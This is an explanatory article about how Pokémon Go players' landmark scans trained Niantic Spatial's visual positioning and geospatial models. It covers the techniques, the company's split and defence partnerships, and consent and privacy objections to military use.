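# Military and surveillance uses of geospatial and world models built from consumer data

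## How phone scans become a model that machines navigate by

Geospatial models are machine-learning systems that learn from images tied to particular places on Earth. Depending on their training, they can work out where a camera is, rebuild a street in three dimensions or tell farmland from forest. World models, a related technology, generate an environment or predict how one will change when somebody acts in it. Ordinary people supply much of the data for both by filming a statue for a phone game, uploading photographs of their street or recording themselves playing a video game. Delivery companies want these abilities for their robots, and armies want them for drones that must fly where an enemy jams satellite positioning. A police officer or a stalker may want to learn where somebody took a photograph. Policy writers call a technology with both civilian and military or repressive uses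 "dual use".

The best-known case is Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players walk around real towns to catch animated creatures. Its developer, the American company Niantic, invited players to film public landmarks and used the videos to build a visual positioning system (VPS), software that works out a camera's position and direction by comparing its view with a stored map. Niantic has since sold the game, and a separate company, Niantic Spatial, now develops the mapping technology for customers that include the defence sector. Niantic's researchers published much of their method, so outsiders can follow how phone video becomes a finished map.

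### What a scan contains

A player scan is a short phone video of a real place, made in the game and uploaded with the phone's position and orientation. Each scan holds hundreds of images, according to Brachmann and Prisacariu (2024) in *Building a Large Geospatial Model to Achieve Spatial Intelligence*, the post in which the two Niantic researchers announced the larger project. Researchers call the camera's position and orientation its "pose", which takes six numbers to describe: three for where the camera is and three for how it is turned. A phone continuously estimates its own pose by tracking how details of the scene shift between video frames. Such software already runs on millions of phones, as Brachmann, Cavallari and Prisacariu (2023) note in *Accelerated Coordinate Encoding*, so a person who films a fountain produces images with poses attached and needs no special equipment. A satellite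 fix then places the whole path on the globe.

Scanning was optional, and a player had to go to a specific public place to film it. Niantic says in a note above the 2024 post that merely walking around in the game does not train a model. The scans show places from a pedestrian's height, at many times of day and over several years, and they include paths and squares that a camera car cannot enter. In late 2024, Niantic received about a million new scans each week.

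Newspapers usually repeat the figure of 30 billion images. Gioino (2026), in *Pokémon Go players built a 30-billion-photo map that's now training robots*, credits all of them to Pokémon Go players. When Niantic Spatial launched as a separate company, it described its model more loosely, as built on over 30 billion posed images from millions of locations, and a spokesperson told Gioino that no single source defines the model. The scans also came from other products, including the scanning app Scaniverse, so it is safer to read 30 billion as a total for all sources.

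### From photographs to 3D points

The classical way to turn such images into a map is structure from motion. If two photographs taken from different spots both show the top left corner of a church door frame, each fixes a direction from its camera to that corner. If both camera poses are known, the corner lies where the two lines of sight cross. Structure from motion works out the camera poses as well as the points when nobody knows the poses exactly. With enough matching details across enough photographs, only one arrangement of cameras and points fits all the images, apart from its overall size, which cannot be determined from photographs alone.

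*A Survey of Structure from Motion* (Özyeşil, Voroninski and colleagues, 2017) divides the work into stages. The software finds distinctive features such as corners and matches them between images. It uses the matches to estimate how the cameras moved, then uses the camera estimates to calculate the 3D points. Many programs add images gradually. According to *Scene Coordinate Reconstruction* (Brachmann, Wynn and colleagues, 2024), the usual procedure is to start from very few images, find the pose of another image relative to the existing points, use it to add and correct points, and repeat. At intervals the program adjusts all poses and points jointly so that the points, projected back into the photographs, land as close as possible to the matching features. *On the Limits of Pseudo Ground Truth in Visual Camera Re-localisation* (2021) describes this step, called bundle adjustment, and notes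 that its cost function limits the influence of bad matches.

Processing the scans produces a cloud of 3D points. Each point is stored with a numerical description of its appearance, so that software can recognize it in later photographs.

### Finding one new camera

Now a person or a robot arrives and takes one photograph. The standard method, as *A Critical Analysis of Image-based Camera Pose Estimation Techniques* (2022) lays it out, matches details in the photograph to points in the cloud, and then looks for the pose that would make those points appear where they do. The measure of fit is the reprojection error:

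e = ‖ p − π(K, T, y) ‖

Here p is the pixel at which a detail appears in the photograph and y is the matching 3D point in the map. T is a candidate pose, and K holds the properties of the lens, mainly its focal length. The function π calculates the pixel at which a camera with that lens and that pose would show the point y. The error e is the distance, in pixels, between that prediction and the photograph. The best pose is the one with the smallest total error over all good matches:

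T* = arg min over T of Σ ‖ pᵢ − π(K, T, yᵢ) ‖

Suppose a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and ignore height. Under one candidate pose, the corner of a window is 10 metres in front of the camera and 2 metres to its right, so it should appear 1,000 × 2 / 10 = 200 pixels to the right of the image centre. In the photograph it appears at 203 pixels, an error of 3 pixels. A second candidate pose puts the camera half a metre further left. The corner would then be 2.5 metres to the right and should appear at 250 pixels, an error of 47. The software therefore selects the first pose. Pictures can give a finer position than a satellite fix because, at a distance of 10 metres, moving the camera one centimetre sideways shifts the corner by a whole pixel.

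Many matches are wrong. One sash window looks like the next, for example, and a wrong match can shift the calculated position by metres. The usual remedy is random sample consensus (RANSAC). The software draws a handful of matches at random, calculates the pose they imply, counts how many of the other matches agree with it, and then repeats the process with a new draw. Wrong matches rarely imply the same pose, so a pose calculated from correct matches agrees with far more of the others. At the end, the software keeps the pose that the most matches agree with and recalculates it from those matches alone.

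If 600 of 1,000 matches are right and each draw takes four, the chance that all four are right is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. Over 64 draws, the chance of never getting an all-correct set is 0.87⁶⁴, roughly one in 7,000. The pose computed from a correct set then agrees with about 600 matches, easily enough to be selected. If darkness or an odd angle leaves only 200 matches right, just 0.16% of draws are all correct, and 64 draws include one only about one time in ten. So positioning of this kind tends to work well or fail outright, depending on the share of correct matches. Niantic's solver, which keeps 64 candidate poses and counts a match as agreeing if it falls within 10 pixels, can redraw a failed sample up to a million times. Brachmann and colleagues put the usual time at about 30 milliseconds per image, and much longer when the matches are bad.

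### Neural maps

Point clouds are accurate but take up a lot of storage. In their 2023 paper, Brachmann and colleagues list indoor maps of 200 megabytes to 2 gigabytes, and building one can take from ten minutes to ten hours. At one gigabyte each, maps of 10 million places would fill 10 petabytes.

Their alternative, Accelerated Coordinate Encoding (ACE), replaces the cloud with a neural map, a small neural network that learns the geometry of one place from images and stores it in its parameters. The network takes a small patch of a photograph and outputs the 3D coordinates of whatever the patch shows. This matches pixels to points directly, and the solver described above uses the matches to compute the camera's position and orientation.

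Training needs no 3D model of the place. The network predicts a coordinate for a patch, the software projects that prediction into the image using the pose the phone recorded, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters to reduce the reprojection error. A window corner appears in dozens of images with different poses, and only its true position gives a small error in all of them. Two design choices make training fast. First, the researchers split the network into a general part, which turns image patches into lists of 512 numbers, and a small part specific to one place. They trained the general part once, for a week, on 100 indoor scenes, and reuse it everywhere. Second, for a new place, the system computes 8 million patch descriptions in the first minute, shuffles them so that each training step mixes patches from many viewpoints, and trains the small part for four more minutes. The finished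 map takes up 4 megabytes, so ten million maps would fit in 40 terabytes.

On 7Scenes, a standard test set of indoor rooms, ACE placed 97.1% of test images within 5 centimetres and 5 degrees of the reference pose. Its predecessor reached 96.0% after 15 hours of training, and the point-cloud methods reached between 95.7% and 98.5%. These scores depend on the reference poses, which are themselves estimates from another algorithm, structure from motion. Against a second set of references, from a depth camera's tracking software, ACE scored 80.8%. It was less precise outdoors, where its typical error averaged 25 centimetres across five landmarks in Cambridge, against 11 for the best point-cloud method. Niantic's description of its service as having "centimetre-level accuracy" fits small, well-covered places best.

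The researchers also call such maps privacy-preserving, because rebuilding a detailed 3D scene from one also requires images of the place. That protects against someone who steals a map, but it doesn't limit what the map's owner can locate with it.

ACE still needs a pose for every training image. The follow-up, ACE Zero, drops that requirement. It starts from one photograph and a rough estimate of depth, and trains a first crude map on it. It then tries to locate all the other photographs in that map, keeps those with at least 500 agreeing matches, trains again on the larger set, and goes round until hardly any new images join. On the 7Scenes rooms, with 2,000 to 12,000 images each, this took about an hour per room on one graphics processor. COLMAP, the standard structure-from-motion program, took 38 hours on average at its default settings, and the two sets of poses were equally good when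 Brachmann and colleagues used them to synthesise new views and compared those with real photographs. ACE Zero lagged behind on larger sites. It struggles with repetitive buildings, with big areas, and with the jump from day to night. (From Tanks and Temples, a test set of indoor and outdoor scenes, the researchers left out two, Panther and M60, because of their military associations. Both are tanks.)

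A map can be built from photographs with no recorded pose, but this takes more computing than building one from player scans, which include the pose. The map's origin is also arbitrary, set by the first photograph, so other data must tie it to a latitude and longitude. A scan from the game already includes that data.

### From separate maps to a shared model

In November 2024 Brachmann and Prisacariu reported 10 million scanned locations, of which a little over 1 million were active in the VPS. Niantic had trained more than 50 million neural maps with more than 150 trillion parameters in total. That averages about 3 million parameters per map, or about 6 megabytes if Niantic stores each parameter in 16 bits, as its published code does. The 4-megabyte map in the ACE papers has about 2 million parameters. So the maps in the commercial service were, on average, about the size of the published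 ones, and several could serve a single place.

Comparing the total of 150 trillion parameters with the size of a language model is misleading, because a phone outside one church uses only the few million parameters that describe that church. In May 2026, Niantic Spatial's home page, *Real-world foundation models for physical AI*, still advertised the same two totals for its positioning service.

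Separate maps cannot locate a camera in places their training images don't show. Brachmann and Prisacariu give the example of a person standing behind a church whose neural map covers only the front entrance. Players have scanned thousands of other churches from all sides, and churches have much in common, so a model trained on all of them together could guess what the back of this one probably looks like and locate a camera there. Niantic calls such a system a Large Geospatial Model (LGM). It is a kind of geospatial foundation model, a general-purpose model trained on large amounts of location-tagged imagery, and is meant to apply knowledge from scanned places to unscanned ones.

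In 2024 the LGM was a plan, while the neural maps were already in use. The post calls the LGM a vision and describes what it would be able to do. As evidence for the plan, the post offers MicKey, a network trained on phone scans of 460 places and presented in *Matching 2D Images in 3D* (Barroso-Laguna, Munukutla and colleagues, 2024).

MicKey needs no map. It takes two photographs and works out where one camera stood relative to the other, in metres. For each small square of an image, it predicts a keypoint, a description of the keypoint's appearance, and its distance from the camera. A pixel and a distance together give a 3D point, so the software can match 3D points in one image to 3D points in the other. RANSAC then draws three matches at a time, 100 times, to find the movement that lines them up. Training used only pairs of photographs and their relative poses, which two scans of the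 same place supply. The network can sometimes handle two photographs with almost no shared view, a small version of the church problem, by relying on an object's shape rather than its surface texture.

MicKey is also far from precise. On 130 outdoor places that were not in its training data, its typical error was 1.59 metres and 26 degrees. About half of its estimates, 49.2%, met the test's standard for augmented reality, which allows a virtual object to appear up to 90 pixels out of place. A rival method, RoMa, produced smaller typical errors but fewer usable estimates. Because Niantic released the scans, other groups could work with them. *Augmented Reality without Borders* (2024) presents a positioning method with lower reported errors than MicKey on the same data, though it leaves more of the images without an estimate.

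In October 2025, *ACE-G* (Bruns, Barroso-Laguna and colleagues, 2025) took a more direct step towards a shared model by replacing the separate networks with one large network for all places, plus a 12-megabyte "map code" for each place. The researchers trained the shared network in alternating rounds. In one round it fits a map code to some images of a scene. In the next, with the code fixed, it has to locate other images of the scene, taken from another angle or on another day. This teaches it to locate photographs taken in different conditions from the scan. The gains were large in difficult rooms. In one apartment from a test set with strong lighting changes, the share of images located within 25 centimetres and 5 degrees rose from 51% for ACE to 93%. Most of that gain came from switching to DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, which raised the figure to 89% without the shared training.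 At the outdoor landmarks in Cambridge, ACE-G did slightly worse than ACE, and the researchers note that their training data held no comparable outdoor scenes.

The training data included nearly 30,000 scans. Of these, 800 came from Niantic's released phone scans and the rest from other research collections, mostly of rooms and household objects. Because the researchers drew equally from six collections, the phone scans still made up one sixth of the training examples. The published research therefore does not show that a shared model depends on millions of player scans, though Niantic Spatial may use something quite different internally.

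*The Large Geospatial Model Powering Embodied AI at Scale* (Hayden, 2026), a company post from February, describes a process in which phones, robots, drones and satellites capture images, software fuses the images into one 3D model, and machines query that model to find their position and identify what surrounds them. Niantic Spatial could already take in data from a variety of sensors and build 3D maps from it. The company was still "working towards" filling in realistic surroundings from incomplete data, as in the church example, and planned for the LGM to do this once it was "fully trained".

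In April 2026, *Ground Truth: Visual Positioning With VPS 2.0 When GPS Fails* (Hayden, 2026) described two modes of VPS 2.0. Where somebody has already scanned the place, the system gives a full pose to near-centimetre precision, as the older version did. Everywhere else it gives only position and heading, by combining the camera's view with ordinary 2D maps, terrain models, aerial scans and the device's motion sensors. Hayden gives no error figure for this second mode. He recommends the system for GPS-denied places, where satellite positioning is jammed, faked or blocked. By the company's own account, then, precise positioning still required a prior scan a year and a half after the church example, and positioning in unscanned places was coarser. In October 2026 Niantic Spatial wrote that it was still building the part of the system meant to understand what a scene contains.

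A separate neural map of a fountain in Lyon helps only machines near that fountain, but when the player scans behind it also train a shared model, they can improve positioning in towns where nobody played the game. Brian McClendon, Niantic Spatial's chief technology officer, told Gioino that the company intends this. It uses player data as high-quality training material so that its models can get good results from poorer, more widely available images. The delivery company Coco Robotics, which has about 1,000 robots, is an early customer. Its robots' pictures are compared with both public and proprietary data, and its chief executive said in March 2026 that the collaboration was at a very early stage.

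### Satellite models and world models

Most of the research on geospatial foundation models concerns images from above. *Survey of Multimodal Geospatial Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen et al., 2025) reviews systems that learn from satellite and aerial images, including radar and wavelengths the eye cannot see, at resolutions from tens of metres per pixel to less than one. A common training method hides parts of an image and has the model reconstruct them, which needs no human labels. Another teaches the model to recognise that two different sensors recorded the same place. The trained model can then be adapted to many tasks, such as mapping crops, assessing flood damage or gathering intelligence. For example, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEarth Foundations helps map our planet in unprecedented detail* (2025) presents a model that condenses petabytes of observations into a single representation for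 mapping and monitoring. *NVIDIA GeoNeMo Helps Developers Build Agents to Speed Geospatial Intelligence* (Casterline, 2026) introduces an open toolkit for adapting such models and for running agents built on them aboard satellites, with wildfire detection as a main use. These models can show what covers the ground and how it is changing, but a robot that has to identify the doorway in front of it needs a model trained on street-level data.

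World models differ in that their output need not correspond to any real place. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), for example, accepts text, images, video and 3D data, and can produce up to a minute of video along a camera path the user chooses, inventing whatever lies outside the pictures it received. Developers use such models to make games and films, to train robots in simulation, where crashes do no damage, and to let a robot try out a sequence of actions before it moves. Niantic Spatial's *Ground Truth: Putting the "World" in World Models* (September 2026) objects that they portray plausible worlds rather than the actual one. *Niantic Spatial & The Large Geospatial Model* (Hayden, 2026) makes the same distinction. In its example, a world model might predict a believable street corner, while the LGM should identify the actual corner. Niantic Spatial sells the LGM, so it has an interest in making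 the distinction sharp. In practice the two overlap. Atlas also rebuilds real scenes from as little as one photograph, and Niantic Spatial wants to tie simulations to the actual sites where robots will work.

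## What happened to the Pokémon Go scans

Players began filming landmarks for Niantic in 2020. In a May post, *Limited release of Reality Blending and PokéStop scanning coming to AR functionality* (2020), Pokémon GO introduced an optional feature called PokéStop Scan. PokéStops are real places, such as murals or fountains, where players collect items. Players who opted in could film one from as many angles as possible for up to ten seconds and upload the video. Niantic said it wanted 3D maps of these places to improve the game's augmented reality, which overlays virtual creatures on a camera's view. It wrote that software would blur faces and number plates and that it would not tie the videos to player accounts. It mentioned no customers outside the game. The feature went to the most advanced players first, and by September everyone from level 20 up had it.

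Niantic began rewarding players for scanning in 2020, according to the game's own posts, though Taylor (2026), in *Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones*, dates the rewards to a 2021 update. On 20 October 2020, some PokéStops began to hand out "AR Mapping tasks", and a completed scan counted as the player's daily research task, which earns a prize (Pokémon GO, 2020). Mein-MMO's *You will now be rewarded for AR mapping in Pokémon GO* (2020) adds that scanning had earned nothing until then and that players had shown limited enthusiasm.

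The 2021 date probably comes from a group reward that Niantic added later. In Pokémon GO's *Power up PokéStops to receive better rewards and create new AR experiences*, Niantic described the mapping tasks as "introduced last year" and added the reward. Five scans raised a PokéStop to its first level, ten to the second and 25 to the third, and each level gave better items to everyone who visited. This gave players a reason to film the same place repeatedly, and a visual map needs that repeated footage.

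### The 2024 announcement and the question about armies

When Brachmann and Prisacariu announced the Large Geospatial Model on 12 November 2024, they listed uses from augmented-reality glasses and robotics to logistics and remote collaboration, but did not mention military uses. Niantic Spatial now lists their post under "Defense", among other headings, on its website. Many news outlets took the post to mean that Niantic trained its models on every player's data, with or without consent. The entertainment site mxdwn described the note about optional scanning at the top of the post as the company's correction.

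Two days after the announcement, Brian McClendon, then Niantic's senior vice president of engineering, spoke at an event held by the investigative group Bellingcat. Nick Waters, a Bellingcat analyst and former British Army officer, told him that such models would be "unbelievably useful" to the military and asked whether governments and armies might buy them. 404 Media's *Pokémon Go Data 'Adding Amplitude to War Is Obviously an Issue'* reported that McClendon "could definitely see" it. According to Bleeding Cool, he also asked whether an army would do anything with the model that a consumer or Bellingcat would not. He said that identical use seemed "completely fine", but that use specific to the military and "adding amplitude to war" was a problem.

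McClendon was answering an audience question, not setting company policy. His test is also hard to apply to positioning. A soldier who points a camera at a street to find his location is doing the same thing as a tourist with a phone, whatever the soldier does next. Under a strict reading, Niantic could sell the same function to both.

### One company becomes two

On 12 March 2025, Wu (2025) told players in *Moving to a New Home with Scopely* that Pokémon Go was being sold to Scopely, a Saudi-owned mobile games company. Road to VR's *'Pokémon Go' Maker Niantic Sells Off Gaming Division* gives the price as $3.85 billion, and Taylor gives $3.5 billion. Niantic's question-and-answer page for players shows how the products were divided. Scopely took Pokémon Go, two other games and Wayfarer, the system through which players propose and review landmarks. Niantic Spatial, a new company, took the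 mapping business, the older game Ingress and the augmented-reality game Peridot. The games site Kotaku reports that Niantic Spatial also owns the original player scans.

The names cause confusion because two separate companies had "Niantic" in their names for more than a year, and press reports about the scans often shortened "Niantic Spatial" to "Niantic". The games company kept the name Niantic until July 2026, when it became Scopely Explore, as announced in Pokémon GO's *Introducing Scopely Explore* (2026).

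The sale also raised the worry that the Saudi government might gain access to players' data. Scopely replied that it would keep the data on American servers and that it and Niantic "never have and never will sell data to third parties", as Animation Magazine (2025) reported. That promise covers the player data that went with the game, but not what Niantic Spatial does with the scans it kept.

Scanning continued after the sale. Under the privacy policy of Niantic (2025), in force from 29 May 2025, a player who filmed a landmark sent the video directly to an unnamed "Third-Party Service", and the games company kept no copy. The recipient would use the video to build "a 3D understanding of real-world places and related technologies and services", a broader purpose than the one Niantic gave in 2020. A company spokesperson later referred to "the end of data sharing with Niantic Spatial", so Niantic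 Spatial is the most likely recipient.

Players could tell very little of this from the game. In the Niantic forum thread *What happened — and what will happen — to AR scans?*, one player asked whether anybody was still using the scans, since the game still rewarded them with Poffins, a treat for companion creatures. In March 2026, *Pokemon GO players learn they trained delivery bots* described the rewards as still available.

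### Vantor and the delivery robots

Niantic Spatial was by then looking for military customers. A 2025 company web page advertised its services for "SOF missions" (special operations forces), including 3D mapping and positioning where GPS is unavailable. If the company did receive the new scans, some players were filming landmarks for it while it was seeking military business.

On 16 December 2025, Niantic Spatial announced a partnership with Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence, an American company that operates imaging satellites and sells to defence and intelligence agencies. In the joint system, according to Vantor (2025), Niantic Spatial locates people and machines on the ground by comparing their camera images with its model. Vantor's software, Raptor, locates aircraft by comparing their video with Vantor's 3D terrain data. Both use the same coordinates, so a person on the ground and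 a drone overhead can refer to the same spot without a satellite signal. The companies planned field tests for early 2026.

In this design, a drone finds its position using a terrain model that Vantor built from satellite images. The player scans matter mainly for the half of the system that serves ground vehicles and people on foot. But Niantic Spatial also offers its positioning directly to drone makers.

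Staff from both companies discussed the system at a conference in London, and Niantic Spatial published an edited version of the discussion in March 2026 as *Building a Shared Coordinate System for GPS-Denied Operations Across Air and Ground*. Tory Smith of Niantic Spatial listed drones, robots, headsets and "soldier-borne" devices as users, and said early tests showed errors of roughly 1.5 metres in many scenarios. Neither he nor his counterpart from Vantor named a place, a vehicle or an armed force involved in the tests.

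The agreement with Coco Robotics became public the same month. Coco's robots deliver food in Los Angeles, Chicago, Miami, Jersey City and Helsinki. Its chief executive, Zach Rash, told Gioino that satellite positioning can fail among high-rise buildings, leaving a robot waiting in the wrong place. As in the Vantor announcement, a machine on the ground with a camera and a poor satellite signal has to work out where it is. Niantic Spatial said it had built its first positioning system from scans made in games, and that the model now learned increasingly from data its business customers produce.

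### Trouw's report and the companies' replies

On 6 June 2026, the Dutch newspaper Trouw connected the scans with the Vantor partnership. According to an English account, NL Times' *Scans by Dutch Pokémon Go players may have helped U.S. develop military* (2026), Trouw reported that Niantic Spatial had used nearly 30 billion player scans to train a 3D model for navigation without GPS, and that Vantor would put the system into drones and other military robots. Jeroen van den Hoven, who teaches the ethics of technology at Delft University of Technology, said the system would not have progressed so quickly without the scans. He said the players had contributed indirectly to military uses, "perhaps minimally but still effectively". He also said it was difficult to tell which parts of the model came from the scans, so his remark about speed is an informed judgement rather than a measurement.

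Vantor denied that it would use Pokémon Go data directly, but it would not confirm whether the scans had trained the model it planned to deploy. A Niantic Spatial spokesperson had earlier told Trouw, in response to questions about Coco, that the scans trained an "early version" of the model. When asked about the defence partnership, Niantic Spatial said it had no new information to share.

Within the week, Niantic Spatial gave Kotaku fuller answers, writing that ground scans were "one component to help train" its foundation models. The use of player scans in training is therefore no longer in dispute, and both companies confirmed this to Taylor. Kotaku reported Vantor's denial more strongly than Trouw had, as a denial that Pokémon Go data went into the model at all. The accounts are compatible only if Vantor meant its own terrain model.

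Niantic Spatial told Kotaku that its partnership with Vantor was "still in its very early stages" and that "sharing this data is not part of the agreement". Both companies told Taylor that Vantor had not received the ground scans. The contract is not public, and nobody outside the two companies has checked this claim. But it is plausible, because the system as announced needs Niantic Spatial's model, not the videos used to build it.

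The company added that its models are the product of training, "not a copy of or a means of accessing the underlying scans". This fits the published research, in which a neural map stores a place's geometry and not its pictures. The distinction is a reasonable answer to players who fear that soldiers might watch their videos, but it does little to reassure those who object to helping an army navigate, since the model itself is used for navigation.

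Nobody has confirmed that the model intended for the Vantor system was trained on player scans, but it probably was. In the December announcement, McClendon, by then Niantic Spatial's chief technology officer, credited "our Large Geospatial Model" with giving the joint system its abilities. The phrase "early version" could mean that a later model was trained without the scans, but the company has not said so.

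Several headlines went further than the evidence. Duwe's (2026) *Your happy Pokémon Go memories were probably used to train military drones* at least included "probably", but BGR's *Your Pokémon Go Camera Data Was Actually Used To Train A Military Spy Drone System* stated the claim as fact. In *Pokemon Go Data Trained Military Drones*, Barrientos wrote that billions of scans "now power" military drone navigation and that players had helped train autonomous weapons. The scans trained models that recognise places. Neither company has said that any armed force is flying a drone with those models, and according to the partnership announcement, Vantor's software handles the drones.

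Taylor's headline, with its "could assist", stays within what the companies confirmed. So does PocketGamer.biz's *Niantic says Pokémon Go data isn't training military drones*, because the headline goes on to say that player scans helped build the AI models. Without that addition, it would mislead readers by understating the scans' role.

### Thirty billion images, not scans

Trouw's figure of nearly 30 billion scans, which Kotaku repeated and Barrientos turned into 30 billion videos, cannot be right. Niantic was receiving about a million scans a week in late 2024. Fewer than 300 weeks passed between the first scanning rewards and Trouw's report, so at that rate Niantic would have received at most 300 million scans. Gioino's description of "hundreds of millions" of scans is consistent with this estimate.

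The figure of 30 billion is plausible as a count of images. Each scan contains hundreds of images, since a ten-second video at 30 frames a second has 300. Even at 200 images per scan, a million scans a week would produce 30 billion images in just under three years. A company profile by Niantic Spatial confirms that the figure counts images, describing a model trained on "30+ billion posed real-world images from ground and overhead sensors".

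The total therefore includes pictures from above, which players did not take. Based on the arithmetic, player scans could have supplied most of the total, but the company has not published their share.

### Since June 2026

Pokémon Go dropped its scanning tasks at the start of the June 2026 season, as Mein-MMO's *Pokémon GO quietly removes an annoying feature in the game* (2026) reported, and now gives the same prizes for ordinary tasks such as catching 50 Pokémon. The change came in the same month as Trouw's report, but the company told Kotaku it was part of the "transition planning" for the move to Scopely. Scopely Explore's privacy policy (2026), in force from 15 July, no longer contains the paragraph about sending recordings to a third party. Ending collection does not undo the training already done, and Niantic Spatial did not promise in its June statements to delete the older scans.

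Niantic Spatial has continued its defence business. On 8 June, two days after Trouw's report, Niantic Spatial (2026) announced that its positioning system and its 3D reconstruction software were "award-ready" on DevX Autonomy, a US Army marketplace. The marketplace is a library of pitch videos that the Army has already assessed, and officials with an account can watch Niantic Spatial's six-minute video. A listing is not a contract, but the company says that such listings allow defence agencies to buy without holding a separate competition. By October, Niantic Spatial's *Spatial solutions for mission-critical operations* listed two further routes, a Pentagon marketplace called Tradewinds and the intelligence research agency IARPA.

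Niantic Spatial has not announced a purchase through any of the three. Its list of partners includes one project for an armed service, a flight simulation for US Coast Guard training with a company called Aechelon. Vantor announced a US Army deal worth up to $217 million in February 2026, but Taylor describes it as a deal for training software and reports no role in it for Niantic Spatial.

Neither partner appears to have published field-test results since the early figures in March. No regulator appears to have opened an inquiry into the scans, and no complaint or lawsuit over them has become public, although data protection authorities do not always disclose complaints they are examining. In June, Tom Sulston of the Australian group Digital Rights Watch called for regulators to judge such cases by whether the use of the data was "fair and reasonable", arguing that most people do not read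 long legal documents before playing a game.

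## The case against military and police use of consumer scans

Sulston and others objected in June 2026 that players who filmed a statue for a game reward never agreed to help an army. Some researchers worry about proliferation, the spread of military abilities to ever more users, which would be a concern even if every player had agreed.

### What the players agreed to

Haye Kesteloo, who writes about drones, argues in DroneXL (2026), "Consent obtained for a game is not consent for a weapons program." He thinks this objection stands even if the military use turns out to be defensible. He does not oppose the technology, and he counts flying without GPS among the drone industry's most important unsolved needs. He has also reported on FirePoint, a Ukrainian company that went through seven generations of drone navigation in about three years.

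The argument is that people consent only to what they understand they are agreeing to. In 2020 Niantic told players that it wanted 3D maps to improve the game. Guiding military machines is a different purpose, and a good result would not mean that players had agreed to it. Similarly, donors to an animal shelter may fairly complain if the shelter gives their money to a hospital.

Floris De Hingh, a 34-year-old Dutchman who began playing in 2016, told Trouw that he had never connected his videos with military drones. He had scanned the inside of his own flat. DroneXL quotes him as saying, "A game should stay a game." None of these commentators cites a survey of other players.

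Niantic Spatial's spokesperson replied to Taylor that players had volunteered under the terms in force at the time. According to DroneXL, those terms gave Niantic a licence that it could transfer and sublicense, so a careful reader could have learned that the videos might reach other companies. But that reader could not have known from the licence alone who would receive the videos or why.

Clearer terms might not help much. The privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argued that such agreements fail because they assume people can understand every relevant fact when they accept. Iris Muis, who works on data ethics at Utrecht University, similarly notes that in five years somebody may build an application that the user fundamentally opposes.

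The company could answer that it, like its players, did not foresee a defence partnership in 2020. But it was better placed than they were to guess where scans might lead. Its founder, John Hanke, had run Keyhole, a mapping firm that took money in 2003 from In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture fund. In-Q-Tel said that year that Keyhole's services supported American troops in the Iraq War. This history does not prove that the company had a military plan for the scanning feature, but it is a reason to expect the company to ask players again when the purpose changed.

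### Privacy as appropriate flow

Lack of consent alone is a weak basis for the objection, because a longer form or a better reward might produce valid consent. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity bases privacy on the norms of the setting in which people share information. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that collecting and passing on information must suit the setting, even in public places.

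*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes every flow of personal information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", meaning the condition under which it moves. Consent is one such condition, along with confidentiality, sale and a judge's warrant. If the US Census Bureau gave its raw data to the immigration service, it would break the norms of a census, because people don't expect that when they answer the questions.

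Her scheme can be applied to a player scan:

| Parameter | What a player could expect in 2020 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The player | Niantic, when it split in 2025 |
| Recipient | The company that ran the game | A mapping company with defence customers |
| Person concerned | The player, and anyone in view | The same |
| Type of information | Video of a landmark, with the phone's pose | The same video, and models trained on it |
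| Transmission principle | Voluntary upload for game items | Corporate restructuring |

A change in any row raises a presumption against the new flow of data. The recipient matters a great deal in practice. Nissenbaum notes that when Facebook users learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained their data, they were angry about who had received it as well as about the missing consent.

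Both companies say Vantor never received the scans, so Niantic Spatial can argue that the partnership created no new recipient for them. Nissenbaum anticipated a similar problem. Her colleague Anupam Datta had urged her to add use as a sixth parameter, and she was increasingly persuaded because one company can take over another and acquire its data without breaking any rule about flows.

She also rejects the idea that whoever lawfully holds data may do as they like with whatever they derive from it. She compares the derived product to a fertiliser bomb. Fertiliser and diesel are each harmless and easy to buy, but nobody would defend the bomb on those grounds. The danger of the product can even justify rules on the ingredients. In 2011, for example, the US government proposed that buyers of large amounts of ammonium nitrate should register. On this view, regulators have to judge the military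 use of Niantic Spatial's models separately from the collection of the scans.

Evaluators can overturn the presumption against a new data flow after weighing the interests of those affected, then wider ethical and political values, then the purposes of the original setting. Military use does not serve a game's purposes, and may harm the game if players take the British game designer Adrian Hon's advice to stop scanning. But national defence is also a political value, and a government could argue that it outweighs the other considerations.

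Mihailis Diamantis, of the University of Iowa's law school, worries about this looseness in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*. He predicts that judges who applied the theory would tend to favour companies, which have more money and more practice in court. To apply the theory to a new technology, one starts from an older setting that resembles it, as scholars did when they compared search engines with public libraries. In a case about player scans, the players' lawyer would say that scanning resembles play, where nobody expects an army to take an interest. The company's lawyer would say that it resembles volunteer mapmaking, and that armies have long used maps. Contextual integrity explains well why players feel wronged, but it gives a court no firm way to choose between those comparisons.

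### From training data to targeting

The proliferation argument comes from *Mind the Gap* (2024), which Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, wrote with Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal. The paper appeared shortly before Niantic announced its Large Geospatial Model and covers commercial foundation models in general. It argues that governments guard against the wrong danger, because policy makers worry about models that might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons while armies already use AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). It cites Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli systems that drew error-prone predictions from personal data and, according to the paper, facilitated a significant civilian death toll in Gaza.

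They then ask what governments could control. Neural networks were developed between the 1960s and the 1980s, and the chips and software that run them have many ordinary uses, so restricting either would affect everybody. What an AI system learns from its training data sets it apart.

Khlaaf and colleagues reject the usual alternatives. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Almost no model had reached that threshold in 2024, and developers had matched the performance of large models with far less computing. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that keeping a model's parameters secret fails because attackers can extract training data or imitate the model just by querying it. Developers can try to make a trained model "unlearn" a piece of data, but comparing the model before and after can help an attacker reconstruct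 that data.

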